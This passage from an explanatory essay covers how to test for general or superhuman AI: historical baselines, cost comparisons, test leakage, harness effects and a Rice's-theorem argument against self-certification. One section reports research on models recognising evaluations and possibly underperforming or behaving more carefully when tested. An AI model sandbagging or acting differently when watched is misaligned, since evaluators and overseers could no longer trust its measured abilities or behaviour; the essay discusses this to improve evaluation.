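Testing a system against a large organisation is the most direct way to apply Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI, but also the hardest, because nobody will hire tens of thousands of experts for a decade to provide a baseline. Past research could serve as the baseline instead. Developers could train a model only on material from before 2010, give it the problems that large research programmes worked on over the next ten years, and compare its results with theirs. They would have to keep later knowledge out of the training data, and there might be too little older material to train a strong model.

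Another option is to compare costs. METR's "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes, is the budget at which people and an AI system achieve the same improvement. It measures human labour, computing for experiments and the cost of running the AI in money, so in principle it could cover a whole institute. But an organisation usually does a project only once, so luck could greatly affect the result of a single comparison.

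### What can distort the results

A test loses its value when its answers leak into training data. Keeping the questions private helps only partly, because developers can still train on similar ones. Item response theory can help detect leaks, since a model that fails moderately difficult questions but answers much harder public ones was probably trained on some of the harder ones.

A model that shows the opposite pattern, failing easy questions but passing hard ones of the same kind, may not be trying. This is a bigger concern if models can recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognises a test might hide an ability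 or behave more carefully than usual, so a low score can't establish that the ability is absent, and good behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use. Tests that use real work are harder to recognise, but evaluators have less control over their difficulty.

The ARC-AGI-3 results showed that the harness can matter as much as the model, so a score means little without a description of the harness. To find out what a model could do, evaluators should try several good harnesses and report the cost of each. To find out how a product performs, they should test it as customers receive it.

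A single number can also hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The same agents would average 74% if nine tenths of the tasks were monitoring and the rest coding, and 30% if the proportions were reversed.

### Can a system certify its own generality?

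*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) builds this dependence into its definition. A system counts as AGI only relative to a set of tasks, how often each comes up, a scoring rule, and a budget of time and computing. It must meet nine conditions, including breadth, transfer between tasks, robustness and autonomy. Majumdar argues that no program can take the description of any possible agent and always determine correctly whether the agent meets these conditions.

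The argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about predicting what programs do. If an agent known to be an AGI is changed so that it first runs program X to the end, the new agent is an AGI if X eventually finishes, and never does anything else if X runs for ever. A perfect certifier of AGI could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. An agent is a program, so it can't be a perfect certifier of agents, including its own successors. Majumdar concludes that any plan for recursive self-improvement that relies on such certificates is ill-posed.

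The theorem rules out only a single procedure that is right about every possible agent. It allows a procedure that certifies some agents and returns "don't know" for the rest. It applies equally to human evaluators who use a computer program to decide, so the difficulty does not come from self-examination.

The time budget weakens the argument further. If an agent has one hour per task, a certifier can run it for an hour and see whether program X has finished. If the mix of tasks is known and the certifier has unlimited time, it could test the agent on enough tasks to cover almost the whole mix, leaving doubt only about agents very close to the pass mark. This would take an impractical amount of testing, but it would not be impossible in the way that solving Turing's halting problem is.

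Majumdar also argues that no finite number of test tasks can settle the question for every possible mix, which is a fair warning about borderline cases. If an AGI may fail up to 5% of tasks, a test of 1,000 random tasks can't reliably distinguish a failure rate of 4.9% from one of 5.1%. But it can easily distinguish 1% from 10%, and the published proof compares two mixes that could be distinguished with enough samples. The more practical danger is that the test tasks differ from those the system faces later, which a larger sample of the same tests won't reveal.

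A self-improving system can also improve without a certificate. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept changes because they raised its scores, without proof that they made it more general, and Majumdar accepts that an agent can improve on the tasks it observes. Without a certificate, the system's tests must change from one generation to the next so that a higher score still indicates better performance on tasks it has not seen.
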